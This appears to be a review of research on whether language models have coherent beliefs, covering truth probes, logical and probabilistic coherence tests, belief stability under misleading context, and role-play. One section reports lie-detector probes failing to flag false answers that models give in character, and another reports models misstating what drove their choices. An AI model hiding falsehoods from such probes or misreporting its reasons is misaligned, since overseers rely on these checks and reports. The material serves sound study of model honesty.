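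The following table shows results for Llama 2 7B on the science questions, at the layer where each probe was most accurate. Without a premise, the average output was close to 0.5 in every case.

| Readout | Training texts | Accuracy | Average output, supported hypotheses | Average output, contradicted hypotheses | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own output | None | 80% | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
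| Logistic regression | Without premises | 93% | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Mass-mean probe | Without premises | 89% | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression | With premises | 96% | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Mass-mean probe | With premises | 89% | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Relevant premises shifted the probes' outputs the right way, even when the probes were trained on texts without premises. The probe directions therefore reflect more than the model's prior belief about the hypothesis.

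But irrelevant text also changed the probes' outputs. Random letters shifted the first logistic regression probe's output about as much as a real premise did. Training with premises roughly halved this error. A larger model did not reliably reduce it, and the corresponding probe on Llama 2 13B had an E1 of 1.80.

These scores ignore the direction of the change. Random letters may raise some outputs and lower others, while a real premise mostly moves them in the right direction, so a probe can be 93% accurate and still have a high E1. Some of the "unrelated" science premises were relevant. One text is about why fog reduces visibility, and one of its "unrelated" premises is that clouds and dust block visible light. E2 may therefore overstate the problem, but this explanation does not apply to random letters.

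A change in credence caused by random letters violates the rule that irrelevant information should not change a credence, but it doesn't violate D or K. It still affects how far we can trust tests of the axioms. If a researcher measures p after one text and not-p after another, the difference between the texts alone could stop the two outputs from adding up to 1.

Schouten and colleagues conclude that current probes do not justify attributing beliefs to these models. They accept that the probes could be at fault, although several kinds of probe made similar errors. They also found no layer where a probe was accurate but unaffected by the premises, so researchers can't isolate a context-free belief by reading an earlier layer.

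The results for premises labelled "incorrect" are harder to judge. On the pictures, the most accurate logistic regression probe trained with premises gave supported hypotheses an average of 0.51 with no premise, 0.93 after a premise labelled "correct", and 0.77 after one labelled "incorrect". By the E3 standard, the 0.77 is a large error. But a description labelled "incorrect" can still give information about the picture. Someone told that "Four children are playing in some water" is incorrect might guess that there are three children, and still expect them to be wet.

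The later layers of the instruction-trained OLMo were much more sensitive to the labels than those of the other version. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction training makes a model more likely to represent the prompt's assertions as true. If so, some of the clashes between contexts occur because the model is revising its beliefs to match the prompt.

### Shifting a premise inside the network

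In a second experiment, Schouten and colleagues left the text alone and changed the model's activations. They used Llama 2 13B and the science questions, and proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the model on a text with premises labelled "correct" and recorded the probe's output for the hypothesis.
2. They ran it again on the same text. In layers 8 to 14, they shifted the activations for the premise's label and the full stop after it along the truth direction, towards "false".
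3. They measured the hypothesis again along the same direction.

If the model bases its assessment of the hypothesis on its assessment of the premises, the shift should lower the output for hypotheses that the premises support and raise it for those they contradict. Both effects occurred, and the largest was a fall of about 10 percentage points for supported hypotheses.

The outputs for the two kinds of hypothesis moved in opposite directions, which suggests that the model combined the altered premise with some information about how the premise relates to the hypothesis. If the shift had only spread a general signal of falsehood to the rest of the text, both outputs would have fallen.

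This makes the experiment a causal test of closure. As with the vipers, a model could satisfy K by memorising the premise and the hypothesis separately. The intervention tests whether the model's assessment of the premise helps to produce its assessment of the hypothesis. It can't reveal a violation of K, because K applies only while the agent believes the premise. The modest size of the effect is therefore not evidence against closure. A model that no longer accepts the premise about New York's winter may still know from its training that December days there are short. The text also still contained the word "correct", which the model could use in layers outside the intervention.

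The logistic regression probe was more accurate than the mass-mean probe, but its direction had less effect. A direction that separates true from false sentences well is not necessarily the one the model relies on most.

### As a conversation grows

A model that corrects a wrong answer after working through the problem has been inconsistent, but the correction is desirable. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process*, therefore designed multiple-choice questions in which any option the model chooses is correct, then checked whether its beliefs stayed consistent after they extended the context. Since no first choice is wrong, the score depends less on the model's skill at solving problems. The method also separates inconsistency from reasoning failures and biases.

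Increasing a model's size did not by itself improve belief consistency, but further training on code and mathematical text did. Yet the models with this training also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues take this to mean that belief consistency and superficial consistency need not improve together.

*Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023), an older study, used a similar idea. It tested models on tasks with more than one correct answer, much as a sequence that starts with 2 and 4 could continue with 6 or 8. The models' average consistency across contexts ranged from 67% to 82%, well above chance, and rose with capability. But even consistent models usually gave substantial probability to alternative answers. Answering 6 in one context and 8 in another shows only that the model had not settled on one answer. It is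 not a contradiction, because picking 6 does not require believing that 8 is wrong.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, a model had to choose a target secretly and answer yes-or-no questions about it, as in twenty questions. The target shifted from turn to turn. A person playing this game has an animal in mind, but the model may have only its earlier answers in the conversation to refer back to. Suppose those answers fit both a swallow and a sparrow, and the model would name the swallow if asked now but the sparrow if asked a turn later. The model has no fixed view about its own target, but its answers don't contradict each other, so they violate no consistency axiom. If the model accepted that all birds have feathers, but answered that the target is a bird and then that the target has no feathers, it would violate K within a single conversation.

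Models can also treat their own words as evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, models answered the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, and their probabilities drifted at first and then settled. A coherent agent should not expect its credences to move in a particular direction merely because it repeats itself. According to *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's answers to opinion questions could also change when its own original response appeared in the prompt. No new evidence justifies these changes, but they don't violate D either. They leave open whether a model's belief is its first answer or the one it settles on.

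### Confident answers that give way

Researchers often measure a model's confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often it gives the same answer. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until other agents in the conversation agreed on Jacob Palis.

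Xu and colleagues suggest that a stable belief is one that fits with the model's answers to related questions. For each of 2,000 facts, they prepared about eight neighbour facts, which could be prerequisites of the fact, consequences of it or facts on a related theme. Their neighbour-consistency score is:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is the share of attempts in which the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m neighbours. Suppose a model always gets the main question right and gets three neighbours right 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. Its score is the cube root of 0.072, or about 0.42. If it got the third neighbour right 90% of the time, its score would be about 0.87.

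They then took only questions that a model had answered with perfect consistency and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. The interference came from other agents, which either gave a wrong answer or discussed true facts about a plausible wrong answer, such as facts about Leibniz when the correct answer was Newton. Accuracy was above 99% in every group before the interference, and the table shows accuracy after one piece of it.

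| Model | Low neighbour consistency | High neighbour consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 70.8% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 77.3% | 88.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71.4% | 81.3% |

The difference of about 10 points appeared in all four models, so the score predicts something that repeated questioning misses. These falls are much smaller than the one in the first experiment, so the figure of 33.8% should not be taken as typical. The size of the fall depends heavily on the amount and kind of interference. When every other agent gave the wrong answer, Qwen3's accuracy fell to 62% on low-scoring questions and 81% on high-scoring ones, but a single agent with the right answer raised both figures markedly. Asking the model to reconsider its answer usually helped, while step-by-step reasoning sometimes made the fall larger.

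Despite its name, the score counts correct answers on related subjects rather than measuring logical consistency. A model that has learned more about Viana's career will therefore score higher even if it never draws an inference. The single-question entailment tests also failed to separate accuracy from coherence.

Giving way to other agents does not violate an axiom either. If several colleagues tell someone that the vice-president was Palis, she may be right to reconsider. Changing an answer after seeing true but irrelevant facts is a better sign of instability, because facts about Leibniz are no reason to stop answering "Newton". To find a violation, a researcher would have to ask about the neighbours again under the same interference. A model that switched to Palis but still affirmed facts that it recognised as ruling him out would have contradictory commitments in one context.

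Xu and colleagues also trained a model to keep its answers the same across different contexts. On 100 newly taught facts, its average accuracy under interference was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the best alternative training method. But they warn that such training could make false beliefs harder to correct. A model that never changed its answers would pass every stability test in this section, including those where it should change them.

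### Playing a role with false beliefs

A model's statements in different contexts contradict each other most sharply when it role-plays. Two studies from 2026 used truth probes to test whether a model playing a character represents the character's false claims as true, and their results seem at first to conflict.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black had models play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements the character would have believed, such as that the "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves, and 120 the character would have rejected, on the same topics. They trained probes on true and false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets and rescaled the probes' outputs to average 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones.

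They induced the characters with a prompt, with biographical examples, or with further training. They also ran two behavioural tests, each using a false claim written as if the model had said it. In one, they challenged the claim ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") and recorded whether the model defended it. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows.

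| Training | Rise in probe score | Claims defended | Answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Character training also teaches the model to describe itself as the character. Emergent misalignment is a broad tendency towards harmful behaviour that can result from training on a narrow set of bad examples. The emergent misalignment row is not directly comparable with the others because the statements were different and included denials of historical atrocities.

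A prompt alone made the model identify as the character every time, but it changed the probe's assessment little, and training on in-character answers also had little effect on it. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore describe ordinary role-play as shallow. However, when the model was in character, the probe's scores for false statements shifted in favour of those the character would have believed, relative to those the character would have rejected.

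In September 2026, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight existing probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* and reported that many failed to flag false answers that models gave while playing a character. They collected 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models. Half were truthful answers from the default assistant, and half were false answers from one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

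In this dataset, the false answers always follow a prompt that sets up a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed the truthful answers after the character's prompt. Many probes then failed. In that position, a truthful answer is unlikely, departs from the instructions and conflicts with the character.

Three further tests separated these properties from truth. In the first, the prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, and the model's answer to 7 + 6 was either "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, or "[11]", which is in the right format but incorrect. The second prompt described a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13. The third used examples with false answers to make a false answer more likely. Every existing probe failed at least one test, much as CCS had sometimes detected Alice's opinion.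 A new probe, whose training data included correct answers that broke an instruction, passed all three and separated true from false answers best under role-play.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Sturgeon and colleagues used one kind of probe and measured how far the average score of false statements moved. Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether each of eight probes still separated true answers from false ones in the character's context. A probe's average score can stay nearly constant even when the probe misclassifies many individual answers. The studies also used different texts. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly placed prepared statements in the user's part of the conversation, whereas von Klinski and colleagues used answers that the models had produced themselves. This difference in texts may not explain much, since Sturgeon and colleagues report similar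 results when they placed the statements in the model's part.

The new probe's success supports the June study on the main point, because it shows that the activations still distinguish fact from the character's opinion. Whether a probe detects this distinction depends on its training data. But von Klinski and colleagues designed the new probe after seeing how the others failed, so it needs testing on confusions they did not anticipate.

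Doxastic logic gives each agent its own belief operator. If a stands for the assistant and c for a character it plays, then Bₐp and B꜀¬p can both be true. Axiom D only forbids a single agent from believing both p and ¬p, so a model that denies in character what it affirms as the assistant has not violated it. Von Klinski and colleagues treat the assistant as the agent by convention. They define a model's default belief as what the assistant consistently states when it has no incentive to lie, and they count anything that contradicts this as a lie, even in character. They do so for the practical reason that a false answer can mislead a user whatever role the model is playing.

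The test of whether a model reasons from its character's claims is the closest to a test of K within a role. After training on answers in character, Llama 3.3 gave an answer consistent with the claim only 35% of the time. If the character made both statements and accepted the link between them, the inconsistent answers violate K. But the model may have dropped the role after making the claim and answered the question as the assistant, and then the two statements belong to different agents. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by asking the model, immediately after its answer, whether it still accepts the original claim.

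## Degrees of belief tested against probability and behaviour

A model that is almost certain of a claim and one that barely leans towards it both answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question. Tests of credences, or degrees of belief, distinguish the two. They can also be stricter, because probability theory requires exact numerical relations between credences.

### The rules of probability and a sure loss

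Besides the rule that credences in p and not-p sum to 1, probability theory has rules for entailment and disjunction:

- **Entailment:** if p entails q, then Pr(p) ≤ Pr(q). Rain tomorrow morning entails rain tomorrow, so nobody should think that rain in the morning is the likelier of the two.
- **Disjunction:** if p and q cannot both be true, then Pr(p or q) = Pr(p) + Pr(q). Someone who gives Ann a 0.3 chance of winning a race and Ben a 0.2 chance should give 0.5 to "Ann or Ben will win".

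The negation and entailment rules follow from the disjunction rule if no credence is negative and every logical truth has a credence of 1. Since p and not-p exclude each other and "p or not-p" is a logical truth, the credences of p and not-p must sum to 1. If p entails q, then q is true exactly when either p is true or q is true without p. These two cases exclude each other, so Pr(q) = Pr(p) + Pr(q and not-p), which cannot be less than Pr(p).

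The entailment rule is the counterpart of axiom K for a single premise. If an agent's credence in p is above the threshold for belief, so is its credence in anything p entails. With several premises, the conclusion can fall below the threshold even when each premise is above it, because the premises' uncertainties add up.

A common argument for obeying these rules is that an agent that breaks them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that is certain to lose money. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 in p and 0.5 in not-p. If it acts on these credences, it will pay up to 0.70 for a ticket that pays 1.00 if p is true, and up to 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1.00 if p is false.

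| | If p is true | If p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on p pays | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ticket on not-p pays | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Price of both tickets | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Result | −0.20 | −0.20 |

If the credences sum to less than 1, the bookmaker buys the tickets instead. An agent with credences of 0.2 and 0.3 would sell both for 0.50 and have to pay out 1.00. An agent that breaks the entailment rule also loses money. If its credence is 0.6 in rain tomorrow morning and 0.4 in rain tomorrow, it would buy a ticket on the first for 0.60 and sell one on the second for 0.40. It can't recover the 0.20 difference, because whenever the ticket it bought pays out, so does the one it sold.

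When a language model's probabilities are inconsistent, software that acts on them can run into a problem similar to a bettor losing money. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes a model that gives a claim a 70% chance of being supported and, when asked the opposite question, a 60% chance of being unsupported. A program that acts on any probability above 0.5 will then approve or flag the claim depending on how the question is phrased.

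### Credences in an artificial language

Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), tested credences under conditions they fully controlled. They invented a language with 200 names and two relations, which work like "is shorter than" and "is taller than". Every sentence compares two names. Fifteen simulated authors, each with a consistent ranking of some of the names, wrote 100,000 texts. Betz and Richardson made 60 such collections, varying how much the simulated authors agreed, and trained a new T5 model on each.

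To measure a credence, the researchers replaced the relation in a sentence with a blank and recorded the probability the model gave to each way of filling it. If the model gives "shorter" a probability of 0.8 in "a is ... than b", its credence that a is shorter than b is 0.8. They measured conditional credences, such as the credence in p given q, by putting q before the sentence with the blank.

Each rule is an equation or an inequality between credences. For the equations, the error is the squared difference between the two sides, averaged over a random sample of 1,024 cases. For example, if the credences in a sentence and its negation sum to 1.2 instead of 1, the error for that pair is 0.2², or 0.04.

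After the first stage of training, Betz and Richardson trained the models further on texts the models had generated from their own strong beliefs. The table shows the main results.

| Rule | Requirement | Before self-training | After self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Credences in p and not-p sum to 1 | Satisfied | No further effect |
| Order | The order of the given sentences makes no difference | Poor | Improved |
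| Multiplication | Pr(p given q) × Pr(q) = Pr(q given p) × Pr(p) | Poor | Improved |
| Transitivity | Credence in the conclusion is at least the product of the credences in its two premises | Violated in over 15% of cases in some models | Improved |
| Conditional entailment | Credence in a conclusion given its premises is 1 | Poor | No clear improvement |

(Both sides of the multiplication rule equal the probability that p and q are both true.)

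The good result for negation is less impressive than it looks. In this language, the negation of "a is shorter than b" is "a is taller than b". The model's credences in the two sentences are therefore the probabilities it assigns to "shorter" and "taller" in the same gap, and they sum to 1 as long as it assigns no probability to any other word. The model could have failed a test that measured its credence in each sentence separately.

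The transitivity rule is stricter than probability theory. If an agent gives two premises a credence of 0.6 each, probability theory allows a credence in the conclusion as low as 0.2, but the rule requires at least 0.36. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that the rule is an additional constraint. Some of the credences they counted as violations may therefore have been coherent.

The most serious failure concerns entailment. If a is shorter than b and b is shorter than c, a model given both sentences should be certain that a is shorter than c, but the models often were not. This happened mainly when the model had strongly disbelieved the conclusion before reading the premises. Betz and Richardson therefore argue that non-extreme credences fit the entailments well, and note that the premises nearly always raised the credence in the conclusion. But a conclusion follows from its premises however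 unlikely it seemed before, so these cases still count as failures.

They then taught each model a sentence that contradicted something all its authors had agreed on. Suppose the authors agreed that c is shorter than d and d is shorter than f, and the model now learns that f is shorter than c. To stay consistent, it must give up at least one of the first two beliefs. Under the standard rule for such changes, called conditionalization, the new credence in any sentence should equal the old credence in it given the evidence. If an agent's credence in p was 0.3, but 0.8 given the evidence, it should rise to 0.8 once the agent learns the evidence.

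When self-training continued, the models came to believe the new sentence and moved their other credences towards the required values without becoming less coherent. But their conditional credences also shifted, which conditionalization does not allow, and Betz and Richardson call the models "at most, noisy Bayesian agents". When models were trained without self-training on the new sentence and sentences expressing their old beliefs, their transitivity errors more than quadrupled and their credences became uninformative. Adding one fact to a model was therefore not enough to make it revise what the fact contradicts.

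### Asking the same question in ten ways

Commercial models are harder to test because nobody can restrict their whole language to comparisons between names. In 2025, Gabriel Freedman and Francesca Toni tested the negation and entailment rules on credences that models stated when prompted and on credences computed from the models' output probabilities. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), they summarise the result as evidence that models cannot report credences that satisfy basic axioms of probability. This no longer seems true of every model and every axiom, since Li and colleagues report that GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly in a 2026 comparison with human judges.

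Li and colleagues ran a broader test on two systems. Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026, answers a question with a probability instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is an ordinary open-weights language model. Each of the 160 test items had three possible labels, exactly one of them correct. In 100 items, the task was to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). In the other 60, it was to decide whether passages from medical papers support a yes, a no or an uncertain answer to a research question.

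Li and colleagues asked three yes-or-no questions about each label. For "entailment", they asked whether the label is entailment, whether it is not entailment, and whether it is either neutral or contradiction. They also asked a tenth question, which of the three labels applies. If all ten answers come from one coherent set of credences, the credences in the three labels determine every other answer, and one can check this without knowing the correct label.

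The table shows the average size of each violation. For Qwen, these figures use the probability the model gave to "yes" or "no" as its first token.

| Rule | Jev | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| "The label is X" and "the label is not X" sum to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| The three single labels sum to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| "Y or Z" equals the sum for Y and Z | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| "Y or Z" equals "not X" | 0.060 | 0.106 |
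| The yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions agree on X | 0.091 | 0.131 |

Both systems also broke the entailment rule. If the label is Y, it is not X, so "the label is Y" should never have a higher probability than "the label is not X". Jev exceeded this limit by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks, and Qwen did so in 14.5%.

Jev gave slightly different answers when Li and colleagues repeated a question, but this noise explains only about a fifth of its violation of the negation rule. Jev mainly gave single labels too much probability. Since exactly one of three labels applies, their probabilities should average 1/3, but Jev's averaged 0.38. An agent with these credences would on average pay 1.14 for three tickets, one on each label, that together return 1.00.

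Qwen's errors went the other way. For the entailment label, for example, it gave the statement an average probability of 0.11 and the negation only 0.42. Yoon and colleagues had traced similar failures to the word "not", but Qwen also gave too little probability to "either neutral or contradiction", which contains no negation.

The ranking of the systems depends on whether we use axiom D or the sum rule. Li and colleagues also asked Qwen to state its probabilities in words, and counted how often each readout gave the same answer to a statement and its negation. The table uses a threshold of 0.5 and covers 480 pairs.

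| Readout | Average violation of the sum rule | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, stated probability | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |

Qwen's first-token readout was by far the worst on the sum rule. It still violated axiom D in only 4 pairs, because it usually erred by rejecting both sentences, which D allows.

The two readouts of Qwen also erred in opposite directions. On average, the probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to 0.74 when read from the first token and 1.05 when stated by the model, instead of 1. Qwen therefore seems to have two different sets of credences for the same questions. Li and colleagues conclude that some of the incoherence comes from the readout rather than the model's underlying judgment.

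This also limits what the comparison shows about the two systems. Li and colleagues still found a gap between Jev and Qwen's first-token readout when they compared only pairs where both systems gave the statement similar probabilities. This check matters because a system that always answers close to 0 or 1 has less room for error. But they tested only one ordinary language model, with its reasoning mode turned off, and used only one wording for each negation. Jev's answers to "not X" and "Y or Z", which mean the same thing here, differed by about as much as its answers violated the negation rule, so some of the violations may reflect a general sensitivity to wording.

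### Why a calibrated model can be incoherent

Developers usually check whether a model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match how often the statements are true. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, whereas coherence has to hold within each case. In the following invented example, p is true in two of the four cases.

| Case | Is p true? | Credence in p | Credence in not-p | Sum |
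|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | No | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | No | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since all the statements it rates at 1 are true, half of those it rates at 0.5 are true, and none of those it rates at 0 are. But it breaks the negation rule in all four cases, because its credences in a statement and its negation never sum to 1, and a bookmaker could take 0.50 from it each time. The four sums average exactly 1, so a test that checked only the mean would miss the violations.

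Some kinds of incoherence show up as poor calibration. Jev gave single labels an average probability of 0.38, although they were true a third of the time, so a calibration check on those questions would detect the excess. A check on the multiple-choice questions would miss it, because Jev's probabilities for the three options always sum to 1. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Krish Matta and colleagues, who found that methods for reducing calibration error can leave incoherence unchanged.

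Coherence alone does not guarantee useful credences either. A system that assigns a probability of 1/3 to each label and 2/3 to each label's negation would pass all of Li and colleagues' checks without reading the text.

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

People's stated probabilities break these rules too, and most of us still say that people have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026) therefore use a more lenient test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They treat a belief as a hidden number that each answer reflects imperfectly, and test whether that number predicts the model's responses to other prompts.

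They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given basic medical and personal details
- whether a certain player is a werewolf in a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which some players have secret roles
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result

For each case, they gave the model 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as a range or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no rule for deciding, and the other 12 presented four decision problems in three ways each. The following three prompts, for example, should lead to the same choice:

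- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs twice as much as an unnecessary screening.
- Decide whether to accept a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

If z is the probability of disease, the bet's expected gain is 2z − (1 − z), which is positive when z is above 1/3.

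In Smolin and Wilder's statistical model, z is the hidden belief. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability that the language model chooses "yes" is given by

logit(probability of "yes") = α + β × logit(z)

where logit(x) means log(x/(1 − x)). The numbers α and β differ between prompts but stay the same for every case, and β must be positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. Suppose that α = 2.77 and β = 4 for the bet. The language model then accepts half the time when z is 1/3, 94% of the time when z is 0.5, and 6% of the time when z is 0.2. A larger β makes the switch more abrupt.

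Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each prompt from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and also did the reverse. They mainly measured the share of pairs of cases that the predictions ranked correctly, where 50% is chance. For the most capable of the nine language models, this was about 80% to 95%. The predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the responses. Weaker models were much less predictable.

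Using two numbers for z, or more flexible curves, hardly improved the predictions. For capable models, the estimates also worked for kinds of prompt and domains that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting them. This is the more demanding test, because passing it means an observer can predict a decision without having seen the model make similar ones.

### How good are stated probabilities?

A researcher who can ask a model only one question can ask it for a probability. In the best models, this answer had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together, measured above chance. For example, if the other answers together ordered 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone ordered 87% correctly, the share would be (87 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 92.5%. Stated probabilities were less predictive for weaker models.

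Smolin and Wilder use the stated probability to set the scale of z, but the result is not circular because the stated probability still has to predict the other 15 answers.

Weaker models also reacted to how a decision was presented, and often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent choice in another form. Such a model might state a probability of 60% and still decline a bet at 2 to 1, which looks incoherent. But if it does this regularly, a different α for bets accounts for the behaviour, and z still predicts its choices. These effects had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder examined in this way.

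This tolerance is also the main limit of the method. A model whose stated probabilities were always 0.1 too high, for both an event and its negation, would break the negation rule every time. Its answers would still rise and fall with z, so an observer could predict them well. The 16 prompts also don't include a separate question about the probability that the event will not happen. Smolin and Wilder's results are therefore compatible with those of Li and colleagues, and a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

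In a blog post on whether language models have beliefs, Wilder argues that for a system to have beliefs, we must be able to predict its behaviour by treating it as roughly rational. Predictability alone is not enough, since many predictable systems have no beliefs. He cites Savage's theorem, according to which an agent with sufficiently coherent preferences must act as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities, which we can call its beliefs. Without such a standard of rationality, we could explain any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and desires.

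Also, z may not reflect a settled view of the patient that the model had before it started to reason. Most of the prompts told the model to write out its reasoning before answering, so a capable model could work out a new estimate each time and then apply the rule in the prompt. Its answers would still agree, because the same information leads to similar estimates.

In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five different pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each one. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers for a case. Evidence from one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict answers given after another, but less well than answers given after the same one. Each model's opinion about a case therefore stays partly the same across conversations,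 but the reasoning in each conversation changes it.

### Predictable choices and unreliable reasons

Freedman and Toni's *Superficial Beliefs* also found that models' choices are predictable, but that their reports of what drove those choices are much less reliable. The study tested eight model settings, based on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B. The model had to choose between two options described by four attributes and name the attribute that mattered most. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. In one of the three themes, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability.

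Freedman and Toni used 400 such problems to estimate how much weight each model gave each attribute. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety and 0.6 for adherence. Drug A is two levels better on safety and one level better on adherence, while drug B is one level better on efficacy.

| Attribute | Difference × weight | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2 × 1.0 = 2.0 | A |
| Adherence | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | A |
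| Efficacy | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | B |

The total favours A by 1.1, which corresponds to a 75% chance that the model picks A, and safety contributes most to that difference. If the model picks A but gives adherence as its main reason, only its choice matches the prediction.

On 100 new problems per theme, the weights predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the attribute that the model named matched the main driver only 61.0% of the time. In an extreme case, GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning on the software theme, the weights predicted 86.5% of the choices, but the named attribute matched the main driver only 36.8% of the time. However, the models did not name attributes at random. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named the irrelevant attribute in fewer than 1% of responses.

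The gap between 80% and 61% overstates how poorly the models report their reasons. When the weights predict the wrong option, the estimated driver favours that option, so a model that names an attribute favouring its actual choice cannot match it. If all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the match rate among those choices was about 76% (61.0/80.4). The chance of a match by guessing is also higher than one in four, because at most three attributes can favour the chosen option. The driver is estimated with a simple formula, not observed directly in the network.

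Freedman and Toni use the term "superficial belief" for this pattern, in which models behave as if they had stable priorities but have only limited ability to put them into words. This need not conflict with Smolin and Wilder's finding, which concerned stated probabilities rather than the main driver of a choice. A person can often say how likely rain is without knowing which clue convinced her. Results also varied by model. GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning named the main driver 85.2% of the time on the policy theme, so some of the gap between behaviour and self-description may close as models improve.

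### Moore's paradox as a test of introspection

Zheng and colleagues tested models on Moore's paradox and found that they can recognise what is wrong with a sentence of the form "p, but I don't believe p" when someone else asserts it. Their further tests suggest how the models reach this judgment.

Zheng and colleagues reworded the second half of the sentences or inserted other text in the middle, to test whether the models had merely memorised that sentences ending in "but I don't believe that" are odd. No model family accepted the altered sentences more often overall than the originals.

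In the classroom setting, the speaker, Robin, only reads the first half of the sentence from a worksheet. As a second check, Zheng and colleagues tested whether this setting made every odd sentence acceptable by having her say "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which was not on the worksheet. When the models used reasoning, acceptance of this sentence fell by 4 percentage points in the classroom, so they distinguished what Robin asserted from what she read out.

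The next test was whether the models work this out from Robin's state of mind. In one case, Robin has good evidence that a skywalk is safe, but the feeling of standing on it makes her believe that it is not. Most models answered that she would say the skywalk is not safe, which follows a norm of asserting only what one believes. Under this norm, a speaker who satisfies K, D and axiom 4 never asserts a Moorean sentence, because she can never believe one.

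But when Zheng and colleagues gave the models the Moorean sentence and asked what state of mind the speaker might be in, many of the same models chose Robin's state of mind on the skywalk, even though they had just ruled out that she would say the sentence in that state. With reasoning turned on, models made this kind of error in 27% to 58% of the possible cases, depending on the model family, and the rate was higher than without reasoning in every family.

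The written reasoning suggests why. When the sentence appeared without a context, the models rejected it in about 70% of the reasoning texts on the grounds that it was an instance of the paradox or that asserting something implies believing it. In the skywalk case, Claude Haiku 5.5 cited such a rule every time and rejected the sentence about half the time, although the context was meant to make it acceptable. None of the texts contained reasoning from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer, but here it is consistent with the mismatch in the ratings.

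None of this tests whether the models themselves satisfy axiom 4, but Smolin and Wilder's method could supply one of the two measurements needed for such a test. A researcher could infer z from a model's bets and then ask the model, in a separate prompt, whether it believes that the event will happen. A model that bet as if z were 0.95 but denied the belief would be in the same position as Moore's speaker, even if it never stated both halves in one sentence.

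## What a failed axiom shows about having beliefs

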